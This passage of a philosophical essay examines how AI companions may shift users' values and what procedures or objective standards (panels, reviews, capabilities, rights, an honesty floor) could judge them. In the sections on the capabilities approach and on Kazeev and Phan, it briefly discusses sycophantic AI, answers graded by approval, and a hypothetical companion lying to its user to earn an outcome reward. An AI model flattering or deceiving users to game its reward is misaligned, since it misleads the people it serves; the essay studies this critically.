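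*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, tried to involve people while they use AI. It asked 12 researchers who used language models in their work to keep a diary of moments when an answer did not fit what seemed right or important. In workshops two weeks later, they worked out which values had been at risk and designed ways to respond, such as sliders for adjusting the model. Some chose not to use the AI for certain tasks. The sample was small and came from the research team's academic networks, so the study can't show how most users would want to take part. But a diary would help the companion user, because in December she could read what had bothered her in January before she got used to it.

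### How the meaning of "fair" can decide the result

Großmann accepts that principles from a fair process are a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but adds that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

The choice of definition can change the outcome. Suppose 80% of companion users want light regulation and 30% of everyone else does. On a panel that matches the population, with users holding 27% of the seats, light regulation would lose with 43.5% of the vote. Someone could also argue that fairness requires giving users half the seats, since the rules affect them most. Light regulation would then win with 55%. Appealing to fairness in general can't settle which panel to use, because both have a reasonable claim to be fair.

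The proportional panel also changes its verdict as the product spreads. Once users make up more than 40% of the population, light regulation wins, even if the split of opinion within each group stays the same. A company could therefore change the result by recruiting customers.

Even when principles are chosen fairly, the people who apply them must still decide what they require in each case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not determine what to do in particular cases, so an account of alignment also has to cover how people and models interpret them. A panel might agree that companions must not exploit loneliness. Ten years later, officials could apply the same sentence to far fewer practices because most people had come to see long evenings with a companion as normal. Similarly, the rule that an organ donor must be dead kept its wording while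 doctors revised the definition of death.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, people's inability to see what a system is doing, and conflict between the people it affects. A fair process mainly addresses the third. A company could adopt principles that everyone accepted and still train its AI companion to maximise time spent in conversation, or hide how the companion behaves with its loneliest users.

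*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) recommends putting less effort into involving the public in training and more into making AI accountable to the people its decisions affect. It draws an analogy with public health officials, who make controversial decisions without being elected. People have reason to accept those decisions if democratic institutions oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that people can challenge. This kind of accountability would help a user of an AI companion if the company had closed her account unfairly. It would do less for her if her wants had changed, because she would have no complaint to bring.

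### Reviews, expiry dates and limits on the product

When people can't be sure their initial choice is right, they can plan to review and correct it. Article 112 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. If evidence accumulates that charming AI companions isolate people, the Commission can propose to regulate a practice that the original legislators overlooked.

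Review works well when an existing standard can be used to judge a new harm. It can miss an effect that people no longer see as harmful, but reviewers would be more likely to notice such an effect if the law required them to compare current users with non-users and with records from before the product arrived.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it, so the rule can't survive through inertia. Supporters of the expiring rule have to win a new vote, whether they are companies permitted to sell AI companions or people who want sales restricted. But after five years of permitted sales, many customers will be attached to their companions and want the permission renewed, so an expiry date can't protect the decision from the product's influence.

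China's ban on inducing emotional dependence is part of a wider set of rules on humanlike AI services. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a safety assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The size threshold is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, because it requires a review before too many people depend on the product.

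Such rules can correct a company's conduct and slow the growth of a desire, but they are less able to correct a regulator's mistaken idea of dependence. The RedNote users who disputed the official view of their relationships could argue with it online, but this didn't give them a formal way to get the rules changed.

### Staged release, comparison groups and advance commitments

A company could first release an AI companion to a limited number of people chosen at random from a waiting list. Researchers would follow both those selected and those not selected for several years, testing their skills without AI and asking about their friendships and what they want. Random selection would address the main weakness of Anthropic's survey, which can't separate the effects of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey, but surveying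 new people each time would not show how individuals had changed.

Comparing users with people on the waiting list gets harder as the product spreads, because those still waiting live among users and may adopt their habits. Researchers therefore have to recruit them early. Even without this problem, the comparison shows only how the groups differ. If users see their friends less but are just as content, someone still has to decide whether they have lost anything.

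A staged release also keeps withdrawal possible while few people are attached to the product. Engineers can switch off an AI companion at any time, but the GPT-4o protests showed that this doesn't undo its effects on the people who have used it. A promise to withdraw a harmful product therefore means less after a million people have used it for three years.

Commitments made before people adopt a product could help. A company might promise to stop sending users messages that invite them back if their weekly contact with friends falls a fifth below that of people on the waiting list. The company would set this threshold before the product had influenced anyone's view of how much contact is enough.

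The commitment needs someone outside the company to enforce it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* warns that companies keep voluntary principles only until those principles become inconvenient, and gives the example of OpenAI, which spent two years describing advertising as incompatible with trustworthy AI and then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. A law or an enforceable contract would be harder to abandon.

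### Rules and designs that change values too

Hopster and Maas (2023) argue in *The technology triad* that technology, law and values all change each other, which would make regulators part of the process they are trying to correct. Ethicists usually study how technology and values interact, and lawyers how technology and law do, so each group can miss effects that pass through the element it leaves out.

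Hopster and Maas use the example of privacy in Europe. Digital services made it harder to keep information secret, which might have led people to care less about privacy. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation to preserve it. Hopster and Maas think that in practice the regulation has mostly protected the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. A patient wants her doctor to have her records but would object if her employer got them. On their account, the law slowed the loss of privacy as a value and also helped change what privacy meant. They only sketch the case and do not measure public attitudes, so it is uncertain how much the law contributed.

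If they are right, restricting companions would shape people's values as well as protect the ones they already have. New York's reminders that a companion is not human may influence what users think friendship is, and so may permitting companions without comment. Legislators can't avoid this effect by doing nothing, but they can review whether attitudes changed after the law was passed as well as after the product was introduced.

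Designers can also prepare for values to change. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) describes three approaches that Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues recommend. One is to write scenarios of how values might develop. For example, if cars are privately owned and only assist the driver, responsibility for accidents may become more important. If driverless cars are run as public transport, people may care less about individual control and more about access. Another approach is to monitor a product in use, preferably in a pilot. Ride-sharing companies discovered only after launch that their services had exposed women to assault, and then improved driver screening and added an emergency button.

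The third approach is to make technology adaptable, or robust enough to suit several possible priorities. A designer might accept slightly worse performance now to protect privacy, in case people come to value it more. An AI companion could let users turn down its warmth, delete its memory or move their conversations elsewhere. But a company could use the same flexibility to cater to users' new tastes, whatever they were.

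### The regress objection

All these procedures depend on people whom AI may already have changed. If a review panel consists of AI users, its members hold the values they are examining. A second panel could check the first, but its members would probably use AI too. The survey of non-users only partly avoids this problem, because Anthropic recruited participants online and so left out people who don't use the internet.

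AI may also run the deliberation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) is hopeful about this because AI could let tens of thousands of people take part in structured discussion, where organisers could previously manage only dozens. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation through the main AI platforms, since no government or broadcaster has their reach. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. But a consultation on ChatGPT about how to govern AI would reach regular users more easily than people who avoid AI. The software would also ask the questions and summarise the answers. OpenAI's study had a related weakness, because the model that applied the Spec had already learned from data about human preferences.

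Finally, fairness is itself a value, so it can change too. People now tend to think a fair hearing requires somebody to listen. If AI summaries of public opinion become routine, people may come to think a good summary is enough. They would then be judging the procedure fair by a standard it had helped to create.

The objection shows that no procedure can guarantee its own neutrality, but people don't need to be neutral to find errors, so procedures can still be useful. If two thermometers are wrong in different ways, comparing their readings can reveal a fault. A panel can similarly include heavy users, people who have given AI up, people who have never used it and users of rival systems. Disagreement among them would show the organisers that there is something to investigate. If they agree despite their different histories, the product's influence is less likely to explain their shared view,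 though they may still all be wrong.

Anthropic's survey contains one such agreement. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They were less worried than the public about every harm listed, and less likely to want AI development slowed. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents, and their priorities for regulation were almost the same. A legislator could therefore act on privacy and child safety without first deciding whether users or non-users judge AI more accurately.

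Organisers can test AI mediation in a similar way. They could randomly assign groups to human moderators or to models from different companies, then compare the groups' conclusions. If groups using one company's model consistently reached conclusions more favourable to that company, the organisers would have found a bias without needing an unbiased mediator. The test works only while there are alternative mediators to compare.

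Großmann's point still holds despite these replies, because somebody has to decide who joins the panel and what to do when its members disagree. But moving the problem from values to procedures can make it easier. Two people who will never agree about friendship with machines might agree that the manufacturer shouldn't choose the panel. They may still disagree about how many seats users should have, and in the invented example the number of user seats was enough to decide the outcome.

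### Lock-in and drift

The methods for correcting mistakes also conflict with each other. Frequent revision can replace a good standard with a worse one, but a strict commitment that prevents this also makes a bad standard last.

Anyone who makes rules that bind later generations may be wrong about what matters. Vetter (2021), in *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*, reports that Marianne Boenink and Olya Kudina warn of "contemporary value bias", the risk that methods for anticipating value change will favour present values. If Dutch officials in 1960 had made their sexual morality legally binding for fifty years, they would have imposed it on a generation that largely rejected it. A permanent ban on AI companions might similarly prevent people from learning something about companionship that they can learn only by trying AI companions. That would be lock-in even if most people supported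 the ban when it passed.

Constant revision carries the opposite risk. Suppose a regulator lets average daily use of AI companions rise by no more than 5% a year. Each increase looks modest, but after 20 years an hour a day could become more than two and a half hours. A regulator who compared each year with the first would notice much sooner. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that the company modifies as it learns from deployment and feedback. This is a good way to fix mistakes that users can recognise, but if deployment changes what users want, their feedback will move the document in the same direction.

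With AI companions, drift currently looks like the greater danger. Most of the rules are new and legislators can repeal them, but years of attachment are hard to undo. The balance would change if a state imposed one official idea of healthy companionship and suppressed the evidence against it.

Legislators can reduce both dangers by committing to gather evidence without deciding in advance what to conclude from it. A law could require a trial with a waiting list, publication of the results after three years and a new vote on the rules. It could also require anyone who wants to relax a rule to compare the proposal with the original standard and explain the difference.

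### Which device suits which change

The devices are not equally good at dealing with changes in capacities, self-concept and desires.

| Device | Kind of change it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of users and non-users | Self-concept, because users can explain what the product has become to them | The result depends on who gets the seats |
| Scheduled review | Capacities, if reviewers test people without AI | Misses effects that people no longer see as harms |
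| Sunset clause | None in particular; it prevents inertia | Attached users may demand renewal |
| Staged, reversible release | Desires, because withdrawal is easier before many people are attached | Withdrawal hurts those who already are |
| Long-term comparison with non-users | Capacities, and detecting changes in desires | Does not show whose desires are better |
| Binding commitment before adoption | Desires that people can foresee and distrust | Can lock in the views of people who did not know the product |

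Changes in capacities are the easiest to handle, because people usually agree on what counts as doing well. Doctors who use AI and doctors who don't both want to find polyps, so nobody would need to settle whose values had authority. A hospital could commit to regular examinations without AI, compare the results with those of doctors who never use it, and change its practice if detection fell.

Dealing with changes in desires requires a combination of devices. Comparing users with people on a waiting list can show that an AI companion increases the desire for companionship from software, and a staged release leaves time to respond. A prior commitment can stop the firm from treating the increased demand as permission to supply more. But if users still want the companion after months without it, the commitment starts to look like the young Russian's document, which held him in later life to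 ideals he no longer had.

None of these procedures deals well with a change in how people see themselves. Suppose a trial of AI companions finds that after three years most users describe themselves as people who need a companion, while similar people on the waiting list say they need their friends. Both groups are content, and both can hold a conversation and keep a job. A panel can hear from both groups, and hear from them again at a review in four years. But to decide whether the companions have met a need or created one, the panel would have to have some idea of what people need that does not come from asking either group.

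## Are there standards that do not depend on what users value?

A panel with its own idea of what people need would be rejecting the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that the criteria for designing AI get their authority from the values of the people it affects. If some things are good or wrong regardless of what anyone values, a product could change every user's values without changing the standard for judging it. The legislator would then need to know what that standard is and whether she may impose it.

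C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, argued for a standard that does not depend on what people value in *The Abolition of Man* (1943; republished as an e-book by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). He criticised a school textbook for treating value judgements as reports of the speaker's feelings.

### The people who choose everyone's values

Lewis argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is power that some people have over others, and that each generation has some power over the next. He imagines a generation that can shape its descendants' values as it pleases, through eugenics, education and propaganda. The few who do the shaping, whom he calls the Conditioners, see moral beliefs as natural products that they know how to make, and they have to decide which ones to make. A sense of duty can't guide them, because they are also deciding whether people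 should keep having one. They can only follow their own impulses, so everyone who comes later will live by the whims of a few people long dead. Lewis concludes that rule is tyranny unless the same standard binds rulers and ruled. He calls this standard the Tao, and he thinks that traditional moralities from many cultures express it.

The engineers who decide how warm an AI companion should be have far less power than the Conditioners, and they may not think of themselves as choosing anyone's values. But if companions change what people want from friendship, those engineers are, to a small extent, choosing people's values as the Conditioners do.

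Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and Lewis's argument needs it at only two points. His claims about power would hold without it, as would his description of the Conditioners, who only have to disbelieve in moral truths. But his inference that disbelief would leave them with only impulse to act on assumes that a value should no longer guide people once they see it as a natural product. A Conditioner might believe that evolution explains why she loves her grandchildren and still want them to grow up honest, and that wish is not a whim. To show that she has no good reason for it, Lewis would have to establish that only objective values give reasons.

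Lewis's conclusion also requires moral realism, if he means that a standard binding everyone actually exists. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on Lewis and AI, points out that the argument can't show this. At most it shows that something bad follows if there are no moral truths, which isn't evidence that there are any.

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis finds tyranny in too many places. Creating someone who will love joy is different from altering the brain of a person who loves something else and doesn't want to change. The woman who used the companion had views in January that the product could override, whereas a small child has few settled values, and parents have to teach the child something. So the charge of tyranny is stronger in the woman's case, even if a companion would influence the child more deeply.

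One of Lewis's examples suggests a test that both realists and non-realists can use, which is whether people believe the values they teach. A Roman father tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If he believes this, he is passing on what he received himself. If he thinks it is nonsense but finds brave young men useful, he is spreading propaganda. A company would fail the test if its executives promoted AI companions as good for children but kept their own children away from them. Because the test only checks sincerity, a fanatic who believes what he teaches would pass.

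Lewis's point that facts alone never establish what anyone should do is more useful to the legislator. The fact that the woman wants her companion in December is a reason to let her keep it only if people ought, other things being equal, to get what they want. Premise 1 relies on some such claim, perhaps that people deserve respect. If the authority of that claim also depended on people's values, a company could escape the duty to respect its users by persuading them that they deserved no respect. Few people who accept premise 1 would accept this. They seem to believe that at least one thing matters whatever anyone thinks, which leaves open whether other things do too.

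### Objective well-being

On an objective account of well-being, some things make a person's life go better whether or not she wants them. Philosophers disagree about what these things are. If pleasure is the only one, the companion was good for the woman as long as it made her year more pleasant than it would otherwise have been. If friendship counts as well, she may be worse off in December despite being content, because she sees less of her sister. On this second view, there would be nothing wrong with a companion that she used only on evenings when her friends were busy.

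A legislator who accepts such an account must still decide whether the companion is itself a friend. Danaher and Sætra disagree about the value of relationships with robots, but both could agree that friendship is objectively good. The account also doesn't justify a ban by itself. Television can make people's lives worse, but few people conclude that the state should ration it.

Many philosophers also doubt that something can be good for a person who could never come to care about it. This doubt has little force here, because the woman cared about her sister in January and probably still does. It would apply more strongly to someone who had never wanted human company.

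### The capabilities approach

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, proposed judging how well people are doing by what they can do and be. *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished or getting married, and functionings as the capabilities they have realised. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach further, argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) that justice requires entitlements that are partly independent of what people prefer, because unjust conditions often produce adaptive preferences, as when women stop wanting the schooling they are denied.

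Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, from living a life of normal length to being able to play. One, affiliation, includes being able to imagine another person's situation. Sycophantic AI may weaken this ability, because Cheng and colleagues found that it seldom mentioned the other person in a quarrel. Practical reason, another of the ten, is the ability to form an idea of a good life and reflect critically on one's plans.

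Nussbaum thinks the state should secure these abilities but leave people free not to use them. She gives the example of the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but support other people's right to vote. Likewise, the companion user could spend every evening with her companion, as long as she could still make and keep friends if she chose. A regulator would examine what she can do and wouldn't need to rank her January wishes against her December ones. The approach would count against a design that left her unable to get through a disagreement with a real person.

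It could also require the state to do more than restrict products. Nussbaum argues that women who risk violence when they leave the house don't really have a right to take part in politics, whatever the law says. By the same reasoning, a woman with nowhere to meet people lacks the option of friendship even if nobody forbids it, so a legislator might fund evening classes before restricting AI companions. A product's effects will also differ between people. Sen observed that someone in a wheelchair needs more resources than others to get around equally well. Similarly, a companion that reduces one woman's options might add to those of a man who can't leave his home.

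Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether to fix a list of capabilities. Sen has declined to, apparently out of respect for democratic deliberation, while Nussbaum thinks some matters are too important to leave to a culture's preferences. If the public draws up the list after ten years of using AI companions, the companions may influence what goes on it. Nussbaum's list avoids that problem but needs another source of authority. She starts from human dignity and offers the list for political purposes only, without a metaphysical basis, so that people of different faiths can endorse it. Her list therefore depends on people continuing to agree about what dignity requires, though not on moral realism.

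People can also dispute what counts as a capability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams raised this question. A company could claim that its product gives people the new capability of having someone to talk to at three in the morning.

### Human rights and their foundations

Human rights are a less demanding standard than a good life for everyone, and courts can enforce many of them. A right to privacy would forbid the company to pass the woman's conversations to her employer. Rights would also restrain the legislator, because someone who talks to software in her own home could argue that a ban invades her privacy. But rights offer little help with a companion that is honest, keeps her conversations private and charms her every evening.

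Part of the appeal of rights is that people with very different philosophies already accept them. Mathias Risse of Harvard University warns that this doesn't let anyone avoid philosophy. To apply a right, officials need to know what harm, autonomy or meaningful consent amounts to. He sees a "structural stalemate" on the philosophical questions behind these ideas, in which several positions remain reasonable, none can be decisively refuted, and sharper definitions don't bring agreement closer. For example, a right to autonomy doesn't settle whether autonomy means acting on the desires one has or requires desires that formed without commercial influence. In the companion case, the woman is exercising her autonomy in December under the first definition, but may not be under the second.

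Risse still thinks rights are indispensable, but he fears that officials will hastily adopt a working definition and later mistake it for the truth. A regulator might define dependence as three hours of use a day because hours are easy to count, and ten years later people might take that threshold for a discovery about dependence. He also warns that companies could appeal to the welfare of their models to resist transparency. People who love an AI companion would be receptive to that argument.

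He advises admitting the uncertainty, keeping someone clearly responsible for each system, and building expiry dates and reviews into the rules. Where the consequences are irreversible, as with lethal force or loss of liberty, he would treat rights as firm limits that no expected benefit can override. This division suits the problem of shifting values because whether something can be undone is largely a factual question, which people can often answer the same way before and after their values change. A rule about how affectionate companions may be could stay open to revision, while a ban on encouraging suicide stayed fixed. Growing up with a companion is a harder case because its effects might be permanent, but nobody has had time to find out. Legislators would have to decide how much evidence of permanence a firm limit requires.

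### A floor for AI systems

A standard could also apply directly to how AI systems behave. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should stop treating people's combined preferences as the target for AI. They propose a minimum standard that applies everywhere, under which AI aims for competence, meaning the ability to solve the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that minimum, they want AI to adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences in values, for instance over how much adults should rely on their families.

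Kazeev and Phan argue against grading answers by people's approval because people say they want accurate answers but tend to prefer ones that fit what they already believe. Raters who can't judge a medical or legal answer go by how polished and confident it sounds. Preferences can also keep a bad system going. Where employers hire people with connections, locally popular advice will help applicants use connections, and the practice will continue. Kazeev and Phan would therefore grade a business plan by whether the business succeeds, since flattery can't change that result.

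Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. As an example of majority-held values, they report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through connections. But people who say this is common may strongly disapprove of it. A more telling result is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

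The paper calls for four commitments. Researchers should optimise AI for outcomes instead of approval. Developers should train a system to meet minimum standards before adapting it to local values, and publish those standards so that others can contest them. Policymakers should welcome adaptation in language and custom but resist adaptation that violates the standards. Everyone should try to make AI a better version of humanity, more honest and competent than people usually are.

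Kazeev and Phan recognise that grading by outcomes could also reward deception. An AI companion rewarded whenever its user saw her family might learn to tell her, falsely, that her sister had sounded lonely. They rule this out by requiring honesty even when deception would lead to a better outcome.

The floor would forbid an AI companion from lying to its user or giving her praise that its own estimates contradict. It would not determine how much of her life the companion should occupy, because competence depends on the user's goal, and Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate difference in values. They describe the floor as "an objectivity of means, not of ends". In effect, they accept premise 1 for ends but reject it for means.

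Changing values may affect even standards for means, such as accuracy and honesty. An external benchmark can test whether a statement is accurate, but it can't establish why accuracy should come before comfort. Kazeev and Phan reply that almost any goal requires accuracy and honesty. Yet they also cite evidence that flattering illusions about oneself support motivation and well-being, so honesty may not always serve someone who mainly wants comfort. For practical reasons, they would let an AI help write a sales pitch, and they would hold the AI to a higher standard of integrity than the society around it. If that society became more tolerant of spin, this relative standard could fall too. They want developers to enforce the standard more strictly as institutions allow, but institutions might come to allow less strict enforcement.

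### Knowing a standard that nobody chose

Even if there is a true standard, people have to find it with judgement that AI may have altered. Carlsmith considers the difficulty of knowing moral facts the strongest objection to moral realism. Evolutionary debunking arguments are one version of this objection. If natural selection gave people moral beliefs that helped their ancestors survive, and would have done so whether or not the beliefs were true, the beliefs are poor evidence of moral truth. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that such arguments make even stating the problem of aligning AI challenging. A similar argument applies to the companion user. If the product would have won her approval whether or not it was good for her, her approval is poor evidence that it was good for her.

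Lewis makes this difficulty worse by holding that only people brought up within the Tao can criticise it, because outsiders don't know what is under discussion. In a dispute about AI companions, users and non-users could each say that the other group doesn't know what is under discussion.

Carlsmith notes that there is a similar puzzle about how people know mathematical truths, and few people give up arithmetic because of it. A realist can also treat a changed judgement as a possible mistake, look for its cause and compare it with the judgement of people the product hasn't reached. Realism provides a reason to investigate, but realists have no better methods for doing so than anyone else.

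Critics of objective standards can also point out that the lists keep changing. Nussbaum has revised hers and expects to again, and feminists had to campaign for human rights documents to cover violence in the home. Lewis's illustrations of the Tao include a passage from Plato saying that a citizen who can't persuade his country must obey it, even if it beats him. Few readers would accept that now. But most people who think violence in the home violates a woman's rights also think it did so before any document mentioned it. They see the change as correcting an omission, much as physicists see a better theory as correcting an earlier one.

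The meaning of a list can also change while its wording stays the same, as happened with the rule about organ donors. Nussbaum's entry on emotions covers attachments to "things and people outside ourselves", and a court a generation from now could read this as entitling people to AI companions.

### Paternalism and a short list

Objective standards invite paternalism, which is restricting people for their own good against their wishes. If the woman is content and an official tells her she is worse off, she may ask what makes him an expert on her life. Nussbaum can answer that her goal is capability, which means people should be able to make friends but don't have to. She also separates justifying her list from enforcing it. She thinks it holds for every country, but she would normally promote it by persuasion and reserve sanctions for the gravest crimes.

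The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. That criticism matters here because the people who interpret such a list will often be more powerful than those it is meant to protect. Legislators can reduce the danger by aiming their rules at companies. A rule against deceiving the woman, unlike a ban on companions, leaves her free to spend her evenings as she prefers.

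These considerations favour a short list of basic protections over a full account of the good life. The company must not lie about what the companion is, disclose conversations without permission, encourage self-harm or obstruct people who want to leave. It also must not design the product so that people become unable to manage without it. These protections may survive most changes in values because people with very different aims need them, including people who suspect that their own values might be mistaken. People can accept the list for this reason whether or not they are moral realists.

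Some users may still come to reject an item on the list. A man might prefer a companion that never admits to being software, and find it insulting that New York requires reminders every three hours. The legislator could reply that people may enjoy a fiction they have chosen, as readers of novels do, provided they can find out that it is fiction. She could then make the reminders less frequent but still forbid the companion to lie when he sincerely asks what it is.

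A short list of standards does not cover the woman who, after five years with an honest AI companion, wants far less human company. If friendship is objectively good, her life may have got worse. Under the capabilities approach, she has lost nothing essential as long as she could still make friends, and nobody has violated her rights. People who believe she has lost something may be right, but to get a law passed on that basis they would have to persuade other voters, many of whom may have had companions for as long as she has.

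## What follows if the problem is accepted as structural?

Voters who have lived with AI companions for years would judge them by values the companions had helped to shape. On one view this is nothing unusual, because people have always judged new technology with habits, skills and ideals that older technology helped to form. If that is right, the problem of shifting values is structural, and no theory or procedure will remove it. People may still be able to get better at judging technology, even with values it has influenced.

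### A marriage without divorce

Swierstra, who holds this view, thinks that for two centuries people have mostly argued about whether humans or technology should be in charge. Some think technology should serve human wishes. Others expect people to adapt to technology, as in the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms". He compares technology and morality instead to a married couple who cannot divorce. Morality is usually the stiff partner, who changes only as a last resort, while technology always looks for something new. The partners cannot make each other obey, but they can keep each other alert.

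He recommends moral resilience, an attitude that is both robust and flexible. Many philosophers resist the idea that morality should change at all. Kant thought moral change impossible, since it would mean that people could rightly condemn someone today for doing what was her duty yesterday. That would be unfair, but people can revise a standard without blaming those who lived by the old one.

When a routine breaks down, resilient people engage in technomoral learning. They consider changes to the technology and changes to morality side by side, as the Dutch did with the shortage of organs, and leave the choice to public discussion. Swierstra observes that promoters and opponents of a technology usually both judge it by current morality, which prevents this learning. Promoters promise that it will serve existing values, and opponents warn that it threatens them. For example, a company might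 advertise its AI companion as a cure for loneliness while critics call it bad for friendship, and neither would ask whether people's idea of friendship should change. Swierstra wants the public to explore such questions through scenarios, and complains that debate about nanotechnology dealt almost entirely with poisoning and pollution.

It can be hard to tell whether a technology is weakening a norm or preserving it. Swierstra describes a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride appear to be a virgin. It helps women escape a harsh norm, but it may also prolong the norm, because nobody has to challenge it openly. Similarly, an AI companion could ease a widower's evenings while reducing the pressure on his town to help lonely widowers.

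The marriage comparison is accurate for technology as a whole, since few people could live without any, but it is misleading about particular products. Google stopped selling its first camera glasses to the public in 2015, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o. People can accept that technology always shapes morality without committing to keep any particular product.

### Privacy and Google Glass

Google Glass is the subject of the best-known attempt to do ethics without an outside standpoint. Verbeek (2013), in *Technology Design as Experimental Ethics*, had already endorsed the view that the boundary between people and artefacts is blurred, because technologies mediate how people relate to the world. An ethicist who accepts this can't decide from outside which technologies to let into people's lives.

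Google released Glass to selected users in spring 2013. A year later, according to *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* (2020), a research firm reported that 72% of the public hated it because of its capacity for surveillance, and newspapers carried stories of people attacking wearers. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Glass to find the new meanings people gave to privacy as they argued about it, a process they called "morality in the making". Their method is to study a value from within the situation where people are working out what it means, rather than apply a finished definition to the device.

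People who object to Glass in the name of privacy can mean different things. Some mean control over who records what and where that information goes. Others mean the intrusion on their space that people near a wearer may feel even when the device isn't recording. Still others are concerned about consent, because a bystander's privacy comes to depend on what a stranger has bought.

A designer who knows which meaning of privacy is at stake can respond to it. A light that shows when the camera is on helps with the first meaning, but does little for someone who dislikes having a lens pointed at her. A cover that the wearer can close or a removable camera would help her more. The third meaning may require rules about where people can wear the device. Kudina and Verbeek present their approach as a modest form of anticipation. It can't be used to forecast what privacy will mean in twenty years,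 but it can reveal a change while a product still has few owners, which makes the Collingridge dilemma less severe.

Online discussions are a poor sample of the public, and some people who write about a device have never been near one. Discovering a new meaning is also different from endorsing it. When Snap was about to release Spectacles, its camera glasses, an essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, predicted much less concern than Glass had met. It left open whether people had good reasons to be calmer or had grown used to being watched. Researchers who study what people say about privacy would record the calm in either case.

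### Values and AI that form together

The Glass study is an example of co-production, a term that Sheila Jasanoff made prominent in the study of science and society. Co-production is the thesis that people form their technologies and their social order, including their values, in the same process. On this account, engineers can't put a value into software as a ready-made part.

The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an online advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Nobody had programmed the algorithm to prefer men. Advertisers were bidding more to reach young women, so a system designed to keep costs down showed the advertisement to more men. An engineer who searched the code for a bias against women would not have found one, because the result came from the code, prices and shopping habits together.

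The experiment also affects the standard for a neutral advertisement. Before automated auctions, an employer who wanted one could concentrate on its wording and where it appeared. Now "neutral" may also have to mean that similar numbers of men and women see the advertisement, which people had no reason to care about before these systems existed.

Co-production explains how a standard arose but doesn't show that the standard is good. "Similar numbers should see it" may be a better standard than "the wording should be fair", but someone has to argue for that. The thesis is most useful as a warning to developers who believe they can settle a system's values before release and then only check that the software conforms.

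### Which human is at the centre?

Many companies and governments say they want AI to be human-centred. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) collects some definitions. IBM promises systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities", and the European Union makes human values central. Both definitions treat these abilities and values as already there for AI to serve. But if a system amplifies someone's abilities for ten years, she will no longer be quite the person it was designed for. Michel Foucault argued in the 1960s that even the idea of the human as an object of study is a recent invention and might disappear.

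*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) identifies five assumptions about humans in prominent writing on the subject: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Individualism matters most for AI companions. A design team that studies one user at a time can find that each is better off, yet miss that a user's sister now calls and finds her occupied with the companion. The paper draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw human life as essentially political because people have needs a product can meet but also decide with others how to live.

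In *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, Braun and Meacham (2024) want a picture of the human that includes performativity, vulnerability and novelty, which they draw from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. Novelty is the awkward one for designers, because if becoming something new is part of being human, a change in people's present abilities isn't automatically damage.

Defenders of human-centred design can fairly reply that a doctor can put the patient first without a theory of unchanging human nature, and that "human-centred" may mean only that harm to people counts for more than sales or technical elegance. The critics' view also carries a risk, because if "human" covers whatever people turn into, a company can call its product human-centred no matter what it does to them. A company would be more informative if it named the abilities and relationships it means to protect, so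 that others could object to the list.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath compared people who try to improve their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. The sailors can't start afresh from the bottom. When they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, while the rest of the ship supports them. Neurath first used the image in 1913, and W. V. Quine made it famous in 1960.

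Neurath was thinking mainly of science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains, he denied that knowledge rests on statements nobody could ever have to withdraw. If even a simple report that Otto saw a table at a quarter past three conflicts with a theory, we might give up the report rather than the theory.

Applied to values, the image suggests that people can criticize their values without a final standard, as the companion user does when she judges her attachment by what it has done to her sister. It also suggests that changing too many values at once is unwise.

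The image of the ship doesn't explain how the sailors can identify a rotten beam. A crew that judges timber poorly could replace good beams with bad ones and stay afloat for years. The image also doesn't establish that the ship is heading anywhere worth going. If the user gave up her sister, her old idea of honesty and her taste for difficult company, each change might fit well with the others. Her values would then be consistent, but many people would pity her for holding them.

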